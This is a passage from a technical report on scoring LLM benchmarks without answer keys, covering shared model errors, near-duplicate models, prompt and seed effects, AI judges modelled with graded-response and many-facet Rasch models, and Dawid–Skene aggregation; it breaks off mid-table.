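A key-free fit estimates slopes from the models' own answers, so the effect of a shared mistake depends on which models make it. A wrong answer that mainly weak models choose gets a low slope and does little harm. But a wrong answer that most of the strong models choose can get the highest slope, and then we can't tell from the chosen options alone that it is wrong.

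### Five strong models and one wrong answer

Suppose ten models answer a four-option question whose correct answer is C. Their answers to other questions have already shown that four are weak (θ = −1) and six are strong (θ = 1). The weak models guess, with one choosing each option. Five of the strong models wrongly choose B, and the sixth chooses C.

| | A | B | C (correct) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
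| Weak models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong models | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated slope | −0.44 | 0.76 | 0.11 | −0.44 |

(The slopes come from adding half a response to each cell. Otherwise A and D, which no strong model chose, would have slopes of minus infinity.)

B has the highest slope, so an analyst without an answer key mistakes B for the correct answer. The strong model that correctly chose C earns a credit of 0.11, while the five that wrongly chose B earn 0.76 each.

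The loss grows with the number of such questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions are traps of this kind, and that the same model answers all of them correctly while the other five strong models miss them. Each strong model gets 72 of the other 80 right, so the sixth model's true score is 92 and the other five have 72. If the analyst marks the test with the highest-slope options, and these are correct on the 80 ordinary questions, the sixth model gets 72 and the other five get 92, which puts the best model in sixth place. The ranking still looks plausible because all the strong models rank above the weak ones.

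The example violates none of the assumptions of the nominal response model (NRM). Each strong model could have chosen independently, with a five-in-six chance of picking B. The fit correctly shows that more capable models prefer B, and the mistake is concluding that B is therefore correct. If B were correct, the ten answers could be the same, so a test of fit can't detect the problem and adding more models of the same kind won't solve it.

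A vote also picks B, by six to two, and giving strong models more weight widens the margin. Choosing the option with the highest slope can give the wrong answer even when a vote gives the right one. If 50% of weak models choose the correct option and 10% choose a trap, while 60% of strong models choose the correct option and 30% choose the trap, the correct option wins the vote in both groups. But the odds of choosing the trap over the correct option rise from 0.2 among weak models to 0.5 among strong ones, so the trap has the higher slope.

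### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HuggingFace's Open LLM Leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, because most of these questions have ten options. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the figure was 60%, against 33% for random choice.

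In a regression on the HuggingFace pairs, models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, while two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. The most accurate models are therefore also the most likely to err together, and their answers have the most influence on which option gets the highest slope.

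Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Suppose models that miss a question choose its three distractors 75%, 15% and 10% of the time. Two such models choosing independently would agree on about 60% of the questions they both miss, as on HELM. One tempting distractor per question can therefore be enough to produce this level of agreement, without any special link between the two models.

When there is no answer key and answers are chosen by vote, a tempting wrong option makes it harder for the correct one to win. If that option attracts 75% of the wrong answers to a four-option question, the correct option needs about 43% of the choices to win, compared with 25% if the wrong answers are spread evenly.

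Models converged on the same wrong answer even more often in a benchmark of Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 four-option questions and found that the models that failed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. They don't report how much agreement to expect by chance. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular distractor, the chance level is well above one third. Five models choosing at random among three distractors would, on average, put 56% of their choices on the most popular one, and a question that only one model misses counts as 100%. The 87% is still far above chance.

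A vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. If each model independently had a 75% chance of being right on every question, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote missed most of that gain over the average because models made the same errors and the same questions were hard for many of them.

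Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. They conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised rule can recover them. Neither conclusion follows. Fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the 98.4% is not evidence of collective knowledge. And a method that only identified the best model, without using labels, would reach 90.5% accuracy.

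*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they calculated how often the two models would be expected to give the same wrong answer, based on each model's error rate and how often the other 36 models agreed on the same wrong answer to each question. The pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected, by about 14% of the largest possible excess. Part of that excess is probably due to question difficulty, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate and doesn't account for two models failing on the same hard questions.

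Some shared errors come from a common convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two of the agreed answers were correct but in a different format. It traces the other four to shared habits. In one, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Independent calculations wouldn't prevent such an error, because the models calculated correctly.

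Other apparent shared errors are mistakes in the benchmark. The hardest Colombian questions included some about a document the models hadn't been given, one on a contested doctrine, and one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". But these mistakes don't explain most of the agreement. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), 15 models estimated quantities that can only be guessed roughly. The errors of single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so by a standard formula 30 such answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabeled, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

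### Near-copies make slopes look too certain

A shared misconception puts the wrong option on top. Near-copies among the models cause a different problem, which is that the slopes look more precise than they are. The decrease in standard errors that Takayama and Shimizu found as respondents were added assumes that each model is a separate respondent. If $m$ models have a correlation of $r$ in their answers, beyond what their abilities and the question explain, they are worth about

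$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent models. Sixty models, the guideline for a four-option item, might consist of 15 families of four with $r = 0.8$. Each family is then worth 1.2 models and the whole collection about 18. The true standard errors are about 1.8 times the calculated ones, so a gap between two slopes that seems to be two standard errors wide is barely more than one.

Published correlations usually overstate $r$, because they include the effect of question difficulty, which an item response model already takes into account. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. On the VQAv2 benchmark, the correlation in accuracy between two models averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. From the full set of correlations, Bugaud calculated that the 17 models amount to fewer than three independent voters.

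That number suits a vote but is too pessimistic for an item response model. If the 0.53 reflects difficulty that all the models share, belonging to the same family accounts for 0.14 of the remaining 0.47, so $r$ is about 0.3. The five models from the largest family would then count as about 2.3 models, and two models from different families would count as nearly two.

No single discount works for every benchmark. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) fine-tuned five versions of one small Qwen model. The correlation between versions was 0.94 on MMLU but 0.40 on GSM8K's mathematics problems. These figures partly reflect how difficult the questions are, but the contrast suggests that models can know nearly the same things and still calculate differently.

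Two models can be near-copies even when their names don't suggest it. Kim and colleagues found that on HELM, two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public statement linking the two.

### Seeds, prompts and answer letters

Dependence among one model's answers affects its ability estimate in the same way that near-copies affect the slopes. A language model usually answers each question without seeing the others, but this doesn't guarantee local independence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two questions rewarding the same narrow trick are linked even for a model that has forgotten the first.

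The way researchers run a test can also make a model's answers to different questions correlated. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had each model answer the same benchmark 30 to 100 times and checked whether it tended to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together on the same runs. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so it can't produce such groups. None appeared in 12 tests where every answer had its own random seed, though the method would often miss a group as small as about nine questions. Groups did appear when all the questions in a run shared a seed or a set of worked examples.

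A seed determines the random numbers the software uses to choose each token. When questions share a seed, a draw that favors the letter B favors it on every question where the model gives its answer letter at that step. With a shared seed, the proportions of A, B, C and D varied between one model's runs almost 12 times as much as they would have with independent answers. Its number of right answers varied no more than usual, because the correct letters were evenly balanced and gains on some questions offset losses on others. The gains and losses wouldn't offset each other on a test where most of the correct answers were B.

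Shared worked examples affected the score. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the example answers, and the variance of its number of right answers was 1.5 times what it would be if the answers were independent. A standard error calculated as if they were independent would be about a fifth too small.

Ali also compared 24 models on 500 MMLU questions, moving the options through all four letter positions. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in which questions the models got right followed the letter of the correct answer. When a correct answer moved from B to C, the pattern of right and wrong responses to that question became similar to the pattern for questions whose answer had previously been C. Most of this effect came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies and so seemed to know the questions whose correct answer was A.

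Because Fei and colleagues read option probabilities directly, random seeds can't link the answers in their data, though letter preferences can.

### Informative with a key, misleading without one

In the example, five of the six models that chose B are strong, while neither of the two that chose A or D is. This makes B a very useful distractor for an analyst who knows that C is correct, because they can give B partial credit and still give C the most. Without a key, the same five choices count as evidence that B is correct.

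Fei and colleagues count "informative distractors", wrong answers that are each the most likely response at some level of ability. In a group of models at that level, such an answer would be expected to win the vote. Newer benchmarks contain more of these distractors, which helps someone scoring with an answer key but makes scoring without one riskier.

How misleading such a distractor is depends on the ability level at which models are most likely to choose it. If it attracts middling models and the strongest avoid it, the correct option still has the highest slope, and the NRM can identify the right answer even when a vote doesn't. In the example, adding one model with θ = 3 that chooses C would reverse the order of the two slopes, because the average ability of the models choosing C would rise from 0 to 1, above the 0.67 average for B.

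Evaluators can therefore sometimes correct the scoring of old questions by waiting for better models. But when even the best available models get a question wrong, there is no stronger group yet whose answers could reveal the shared mistake.

Shared errors also threaten the inferred answers more than the ranking of models. Wullschleger and colleagues, whose statistical models treat the correct labels as hidden, recovered annotators' abilities reliably on every dataset except one, but recovered item difficulty less consistently. If models share a mistake on only a few of many questions, most of their ranks will barely change. The shared mistakes mainly lower the score of the model that avoids them, which may be the one an evaluator is trying to find. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one strong model's answers as the key, which inflated the scores of models weaker than that model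 and lowered those of stronger ones.

### One model per family

Keeping one model from each family removes most of the false precision that near-copies create. When Ali scored a question as correct only if a model answered it correctly in all four rotations, a weak sign of extra structure remained. It disappeared whenever he kept just one model from each group of closely related models, but remained when he removed the same number of other models at random.

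Keeping only one model per family shrinks the sample. The 189 models that Fei and colleagues used come from 64 families, so one from each would barely meet the guideline of 60 models for four-option items and fall far short of the 180 for ten-option items. An analyst could instead keep every model and estimate the standard errors by resampling whole families, which accounts for the similarity of models within a family.

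Neither approach prevents mistakes that several model families share. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the models grouped more by ability than by origin. Giving each family an equal vote can also give weak families too much influence. On VQAv2, Bugaud reduced each family's answers to one before the families voted. This recovered 26% of the questions that the best model had answered correctly and an ordinary weighted vote had answered wrongly, but it lost slightly more on easy questions.

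How differently two models write might predict their shared errors better than whether they belong to the same family. Tieman and Markou compared models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts by measuring how well a file-compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, after adjusting for how often each character occurred. Pairs that differed more by this measure tended to share fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The average partial rank correlation was weak, at −0.22, but it was about twice as strong on Humanity's Last Exam. The measure needs no answer key, so it could help choose models for a key-free fit, but nobody has tested whether that improves the results.

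### Rotating the options

Rotating the answer options separates a model's preference for a letter from its preference for an answer. Ali's rule counts only questions answered correctly in all four rotations, which requires an answer key. Without a key, an analyst can keep only the answers where the model chooses the same content in every rotation. A model that guesses from a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 64 chance of passing this test on a given question. The test takes four times as many runs, or ten times as many for ten options.

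Rotating the answer options doesn't expose a misconception, because a model that mistakes B for the correct answer will choose it wherever it appears. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied financial questions in several ways and found cases where a model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Such a model looks perfectly reliable by any measure based on agreement. Rotation therefore removes noise from the slopes but leaves shared misconceptions in place, and may make them look more convincing.

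### Anchors among suspected misconceptions

Only evidence from outside the models' answers can distinguish a trap from a hard question that strong models get right. An expert can't check every question, so someone has to choose which ones to review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question from its statistics exams that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that two had wrong keys. Without a key, the equivalent is to review the questions where strong models converge on an option that weaker ones don't favor.

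Disagreement among strong models also helps find errors. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those 686, about a quarter. An expert who checked only split questions would find many errors made by the majority but none made by all the models, so some anchors should come from questions where all the strong models agree.

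Anchors of this kind can correct individual items and also show which model to trust on unverified ones. In the 100-question test, suppose an expert verifies five of the 20 traps, and the sixth strong model gets all five right while each of the other five gets all five wrong. That is good evidence for trusting the sixth model's answers on the remaining 15. This works only if the traps have something in common, because a model that avoids one misconception in physics may hold another in law.

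Trap questions should not set the direction of the ability scale, because when strong models get one wrong, a correct scale can look reversed. Ordinary questions with verified answers are better for setting the direction.

A sample of anchors also lets the analyst estimate how often strong models agree on a wrong answer, but not identify which of the unchecked answers are wrong. If an expert checks 30 randomly chosen questions on which the strong models agree and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. The estimate also applies only to questions like those the expert could check. To extend it to questions no expert can settle, the analyst has to assume that strong models share misconceptions about as often on those questions as on ones people can already solve, and they may well share them more often.

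## Can free-form answers be given partial credit when the grader is another model?

People usually ask an AI system for a free-form answer, such as a proof, a summary or a diagnosis, and rarely give it a list of options. The nominal response model (NRM) and partial credit models can't use these replies until someone turns them into categories. One way is to group replies that mean the same thing and treat each group as an option. The other is to have a judge, now often another AI model, place each reply on a scale.

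### Groups of answers and levels of credit

Grouping answers by meaning keeps the NRM's main advantage, which is that it needs no gold label, because a grader can decide whether two answers mean the same thing without knowing whether either is right. It works best for short answers. Suppose 50 models answer a question about a quantity, and 30 answer 240, 12 answer 150, and the other eight each give a different number. That makes ten groups and 18 free parameters. Eight of the groups contain a single model, so each of their slopes reflects little more than that model's ability.

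The options of a multiple-choice question are fixed, but the list of groups can change whenever a new model is added. If a 51st model gives a new number, the item gains an eleventh group and two more parameters, and the analyst has to refit the item. A new answer can also fit more than one existing group, as "about 200" might belong with both 190 and 210, which had been separate. Pooling rare answers as "other" keeps the list short, but on a very hard question the only correct answer may be among them. Long answers rarely form groups, since two essays almost never make all the same points.

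A rubric avoids these problems by fixing the levels in advance. *BLUEX v2* (2026) contains open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and an AI judge called Sabiá-4 decides whether each answer meets each criterion in a rubric. In one example, an answer about muscle contraction identifies the energy source and names the relevant proteins but leaves out a step of the mechanism. It meets two of the three criteria and scores 6.67 out of 10. An answer that explained the mechanism but omitted the proteins would get the same score, so the score doesn't show which part was missing.

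A rubric also depends on somebody knowing what a good answer contains. Sabiá-4 wrote the BLUEX rubrics from official expected answers. For an unsolved question there are none, and a judge that wrote the rubric would be grading other models against its own idea of the solution. (Sabiá-4 is also one of the 21 models that the benchmark evaluates, so it grades itself.)

### The graded response model

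The partial credit models can handle ordered grades, and so can the graded response model (GRM), which Samejima published in 1969. It gives the probability that an answer of quality θ receives level $k$ or higher:

$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

The probability of exactly level $k$ is the probability of at least $k$ minus the probability of at least $k+1$. Here θ describes an answer, whereas in earlier models it described a test-taker.

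Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive the formula by treating the judge's impression of an answer as the answer's quality plus random noise. The thresholds $\beta_k$ divide the range of possible impressions into bands, and the judge reports the band in which its impression falls. A larger $\alpha$ means less noise.

The generalized partial credit model (GPCM) compares neighboring levels, while the graded response model (GRM) compares everything at or above a level with everything below it, so the same thresholds mean different things in the two models. With thresholds of −1 and 1 and a discrimination of 1, an essay at θ = 0 has a 58% chance of a Pass, the middle of three levels, in the GPCM but 46% in the GRM. The thresholds must increase in the GRM because swapping them, which the GPCM allows, would give a Pass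 a probability of −46%.

The GRM also still holds when an analyst combines two neighboring levels. The threshold between them disappears and the others keep their meaning, whereas a GPCM with merged levels is no longer a GPCM. This is useful with AI judges, which often underuse part of the scale. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked language models to rate texts from 1 to 9. When rating how negative campaign advertisements were, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8.

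### Harsh and lenient judges

When several judges grade answers, some will be stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model adds a term for this to the partial credit model. In the version that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use, the log-odds of level $k$ against level $k-1$ are

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_n$ is the quality of answer $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$, $\rho_j$ is the severity of judge $j$ and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for level $k$. A harsher judge lowers the odds of every higher level by the same factor.

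Only the difference between quality and severity affects the grades, which causes trouble when judges grade different answers. Suppose judge 1 grades only model P's answers and passes 50% of them, while judge 2 grades only model Q's and passes 73%. With a single pass-or-fail criterion and $\delta$ and $\tau$ set to zero, all three of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Quality of P's answers | Severity of judge 1 | Quality of Q's answers | Severity of judge 2 | Share of P's answers that judge 2 would pass |
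|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 88% |

Q is better than P in the first row, equal in the second and worse in the third. More grades of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but having judge 2 also grade some of P's answers can, because each explanation predicts a different pass rate for them (last column). The overlap between judges can be indirect, with judges 1 and 2 grading some of the same answers and judges 2 and 3 sharing others. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has complete overlap because all five of its AI judges grade every response.

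Having judges grade the same answers shows only how the judges differ in severity. Even if every judge grades every answer, adding 1 to the quality of every answer and to the severity of every judge changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to fix a reference point, for instance by setting the judges' average severity to zero or by giving human graders a severity of zero. The first choice is enough to rank answers, but it can't show whether the judges as a group are too harsh.

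AI judges can differ widely in how harshly they grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 of them score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. An evaluator who gave one school's essays to the lenient judge and another's to the harsh one could mistake that 219-point gap for a difference in writing. The judges' correlations with the human scores were nonetheless similar, from 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant difference in scores doesn't affect correlation.

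The judges also shared a bias. On four sets of English essays, all 11 judges that took part were harsher than two trained human graders, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scoring range. The two humans differed from each other by about 1%. An analyst who had only the AI judges' scores and set their average severity to zero would have classed some judges as lenient and others as harsh.

A single severity term per judge can correct only a difference that is the same for every essay. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and on a third they were harsher on the weak ones.

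### A judge can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing

Choi and colleagues used the GRM to diagnose judges one at a time. They treated the outputs being judged (summaries, dialogue responses and images) as the test-takers, and four versions of the judging prompt as the items: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but all four share one quality estimate for each output. They rejected the NRM because it ignores the order of the ratings, and the partial credit model because it gives every item the same discrimination, though the GPCM lets discrimination vary by item.

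One study tested seven model judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two ways. The first test checked whether outputs with the same rating varied in estimated quality by a similar amount under each prompt. The second measured how reliable the quality estimates were. No judge met both standards on every criterion, though GPT-4o met both on three of the four criteria for news summaries. When judging whether a dialogue response was understandable, every judge had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53, well below the usual minimum of 0.7. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

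For images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than on most of the text tasks, yet the judges' ratings had correlations near zero with human ratings. The quality estimate is better described as the judge's stable opinion of the output, since it includes any preference the judge has under all four prompts. Choi and colleagues describe it as an intrinsic property of the output. The prompts are also nearly identical, so treating them as independent items probably makes the reliability look too high, just as near-copies among models make slopes look too precise.

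Their comparison with humans has a related weakness. They suggest that a judge is too strict or too lenient if its quality estimates have a similar spread to the human ones but lie far from them. But they fit each judge separately and assume an average quality of zero, so most of any overall harshness shows up in the thresholds instead of the quality estimates.

### Grading students' short answers

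A judge's mistakes are easier to study when experts have already graded the answers. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, treated the graders as test-takers and each student answer as an item. Seventeen small open-weight models graded students' answers to science questions. A grader succeeded on an item if it chose the same label as the expert: correct, partially correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject. The analysis used a Rasch model with an extra term for each combination of grader and question, because a grader that misinterprets a question may misgrade many students' answers to it, which would violate local independence.

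On the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, the five graders that the paper compares most closely were right between 2% and 17% of the time, while choosing randomly among the five labels would be right 20% of the time. Their accuracy is low partly because an answer counts as hard when the graders get it wrong. The direction of the errors is more informative. As answers got harder, graders increasingly labeled them "partially correct", regardless of the expert's label. They also often marked hard answers as correct when the answers were only partially correct.

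This is a serious problem for partial credit because, if a judge uses the middle level when it is unsure, that level mixes answers that deserve half credit with answers the judge couldn't assess. The hard answers also tended to be less similar to the reference answer and to other students' answers. An original solution to an open problem would probably be dissimilar in both ways.

### Political leaning, where no answer is correct

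The GPCM can also measure a trait, such as political ideology, for which neither end of the scale is correct. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, gave six models 105 statements on economic and social policy. Two were the standard ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model, and the other four were copies that the researchers had fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative in the American sense. The models replied in free-form text, and another language model, Mistral Small, sorted each reply into strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree or prefer not to answer.

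The analysis first used a two-parameter logistic model to estimate each language model's tendency to refuse, then used a generalized partial credit model to place the remaining answers on a scale from left to right. This separation is sensible because treating a refusal as a middle position would confuse avoiding a question with being moderate. ChatGPT avoided taking a position 93% of the time and Llama 55%, while the fine-tuned copies did so between 0.4% and 13%. When ChatGPT and Llama did answer, each fell between its liberal and conservative copies.

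The fine-tuned copies show which end of the scale is which, so reversing it would do no harm. They anchor the scale without anyone having to say which political answers are right. But because they also define the scale, a model that falls between them is only less extreme than models trained to take sides. ChatGPT's position is based on the roughly eight of 105 statements that it answered on a typical run. The 630 replies to each statement also came from just six models, not 630 independent respondents. The study is good evidence that the method can separate refusal from political leaning, but weak evidence that standard models are politically balanced.

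Mistral Small classified every reply, so its errors could shift the whole scale. If it tended to classify cautious conservative replies as agreement but cautious liberal ones as refusals, no parameter in either stage would show this bias.

### When all the judges share a bias

The same problem arises with any number of judges. Suppose a short answer has a quality of 1, a long one has a quality of 0.5, and every judge overrates long answers by 1. The grades are then exactly what unbiased judges would give if the long answer had a quality of 1.5. The many-facet model therefore estimates its quality as 1.5 and ranks the worse answer first, while fitting the grades perfectly. Adding judges with the same bias makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate, because the partial credit still reflects the judges' shared standard.

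Weighting the judges doesn't help with this. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) fits a graded response model in which each judge has its own thresholds and discrimination, so judges whose scores follow the shared quality estimate more closely get more weight. The method uses no human labels. It sets the direction of the quality scale by assuming that better answers never get lower expected scores from any judge, and as a safeguard it reverses the estimates if they disagree with the plain average of the scores.

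On 1,600 news summaries with five judges, the weighted estimates had a correlation of 0.556 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for the plain average. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random scores, the plain average's correlation fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while that of the weighted estimates stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. Judges with higher weights also tended to agree more with humans.

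Random judges are the easiest to detect because they agree with no other judge. But if four of five judges overrate long answers, the fifth seems not to follow quality and gets less weight. Ahn leaves dependence between judges to later work, but the risk is real, given how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions.

Evidence is mixed on how far the standard shared by AI judges differs from a human one. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the many-facet model separately to eight human raters and 17 AI judges of the same 1,600 summaries. The AI panel's estimates were more reliable than the human panel's (0.95 against 0.86), but the correlation between the two sets was only 0.37. Part of the gap came from weak raters on both sides, since the correlation was 0.69 with only the three human experts and the seven largest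 AI judges. Those seven judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones might agree more closely with humans.

Sachdeva and Boudol found much closer agreement when nine larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how hateful online comments were. Comment scores on a scale built only from the AI ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with scores on a scale built from human ratings. The scales still differed at the extreme end, where the AI models were less likely than people to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. Across 33 models, the more capable ones also tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful. A panel of the strongest available judges may therefore agree partly because its members are similarly strict.

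### What a sample graded by experts can repair

A sample graded by human experts provides a reference that overlap among AI judges can't. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays, using human scores on a few essays to correct each judge's average and then measuring the typical error on other essays. Without correction, the error was 191 points. Ten human-graded essays reduced it to 167, 30 to 162 and 100 to 160. Adjusting the spread of each judge's scores as well reduced it to 154.

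A small sample is therefore enough to get most of the benefit of a constant correction. The large error that remains comes from disagreement about particular essays, though some of it may be due to the human scores, since each essay had only one set and nobody recorded who gave it. Asking the same judge again doesn't help much either, because the average of repeated scores converges on the score that judge tends to give.

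The remaining error matters most when scores are used to make decisions. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Correcting the judge's scores with 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

The correction also has to be redone when the judge changes. When the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points, which would look like a sharp decline in students' writing. Correcting each version against the same 100 human-graded essays removed the false decline almost entirely. Regrading 20 fixed essays with both versions, which requires no human scores, would usually have detected four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied.

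If the judges' bias depends on something visible, such as length, an analyst can estimate it from the expert sample and subtract it from the other answers' scores. This works only for features that the analyst thought to check and that vary enough within the sample. Experts can also focus on what AI judges are worst at rating. In the study of summaries, AI judges' ratings were most erratic relative to humans' on whether a summary was consistent with its source, which a person can check by reading both.

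An open problem may have no source to consult. Experts can still point out errors they recognize in an attempted solution and correct AI judges that miss them. But they can't supply a reference for answers whose quality they can't judge, so for those answers the AI judges' shared standard remains the only standard in the model.

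## How do other methods estimate accuracy without labels?

Several doctors may record different findings for the same patient, with no way to tell who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model for such records that estimates each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unknown. They designed it for data without an answer key. Bock's nominal response model (NRM) also works without a key, although it was not designed for that purpose.

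### A hidden true answer for every question

In the Dawid–Skene model, each question has a hidden true answer, and each respondent reports it with some reliability. The simplest version gives respondent $j$ a single reliability $\pi_j$. On a question with $K$ options, the respondent chooses the true answer with probability $\pi_j$ and each of the others with probability $(1-\pi_j)/(K-1)$.

The full version gives each respondent a table of error rates, with one row for each possible true answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes it in detail. If doctors grade health from 1 to 4, the table can show that one doctor often records a 2 as a 3. On a multiple-choice test, where the letters A to D have no fixed meaning, the table would mostly reflect respondents' preferences for particular letters.

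The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm estimates the reliabilities and the true answers together by alternating two steps:

1. Take the current reliabilities as correct and calculate the probability that each option is the true answer. Every respondent who chose an option multiplies its odds by $(K-1)\pi_j/(1-\pi_j)$.
2. Take those probabilities as correct and set each respondent's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.

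Suppose models X, Y and Z answer 100 four-option questions, and all three start with a reliability of 0.6. Each model's choice multiplies the chosen option's weight by 3 × 0.6/0.4 = 4.5. When Y and Z choose the same option and X chooses another, their option gets a weight of 4.5² = 20.25, X's option gets 4.5, and the other two get 1 each. X's answer therefore has a probability of 4.5/26.75, or 17%.

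| Pattern of answers | Questions | Probability of X's answer, first round | Probability of X's answer, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 32 | 97% | 99% |
| X and Y agree, Z differs | 32 | 76% | 97% |
| X and Z agree, Y differs | 15 | 76% | 90% |
| Y and Z agree, X differs | 8 | 17% | 54% |
| All three differ | 13 | 31% | 71% |

Averaging the first-round probabilities over the 100 questions gives reliabilities of 0.72 for X, 0.68 for Y and 0.58 for Z. More rounds spread these estimates further apart, until they settle near 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. X's vote now multiplies an answer's odds by 27, Y's by 7 and Z's by 3. Y and Z together multiply the odds by only 21, so X's answer becomes the more likely one on the eight questions where they outvote it. X has more weight only because it agreed with the others more often than they agreed with each other.

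Anthropologists arrived at the same idea in cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) introduced in *Culture as Consensus*. The weighted votes that Jobmann tested on simulated exams come from this theory. A competence of $D$ means a reliability of $\pi = D + (1-D)/K$, so X's reliability of 0.90 corresponds to a competence of 0.87. Romney and colleagues tried the method on a general-information test whose answers they knew, then used it on disease classification in Guatemala. They reported good results in familiar domains from as few as four informants.

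The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that informants answer independently, and that all questions are equally hard. If all three held, whether one informant got a question right would barely correlate with whether another did. The correlations Bugaud measured across families of language models are far too high to fit these assumptions.

An anthropologist can also treat a village's shared belief about a disease as the right answer to a question about the village's culture, even if the belief is bad medicine. An evaluator of factual questions can't assume that a shared belief is correct. Replacing the villagers with language models also makes the anthropologist's assumption unsafe, because the models' shared belief may not be the villagers'. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applied the theory to ten language models and to people in ten countries. On perceptions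 of science and technology, the models showed a consensus that the people didn't have, and even where the two matched, the models tended to agree too much.

### Support for an answer, or change in support

The Dawid–Skene model has far fewer parameters than the NRM. For nine models and 1,000 four-option questions, its simple version estimates nine reliabilities, while the NRM has 6,000 item parameters. The Dawid–Skene model can therefore be used with only a few respondents, but it treats all distractors alike and ignores differences in question difficulty.

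The two models can also choose different answers from the same data. With positive weights, the Dawid–Skene model chooses the option with the most weighted support. Choosing the option with the highest NRM slope instead depends on how support changes with ability. Here are two invented questions, each with a correct option and one tempting wrong one:

| | Weak models: correct / trap | Strong models: correct / trap | Dawid–Skene chooses | Highest slope |
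|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 50% / 10% | 60% / 30% | Correct option | Trap |
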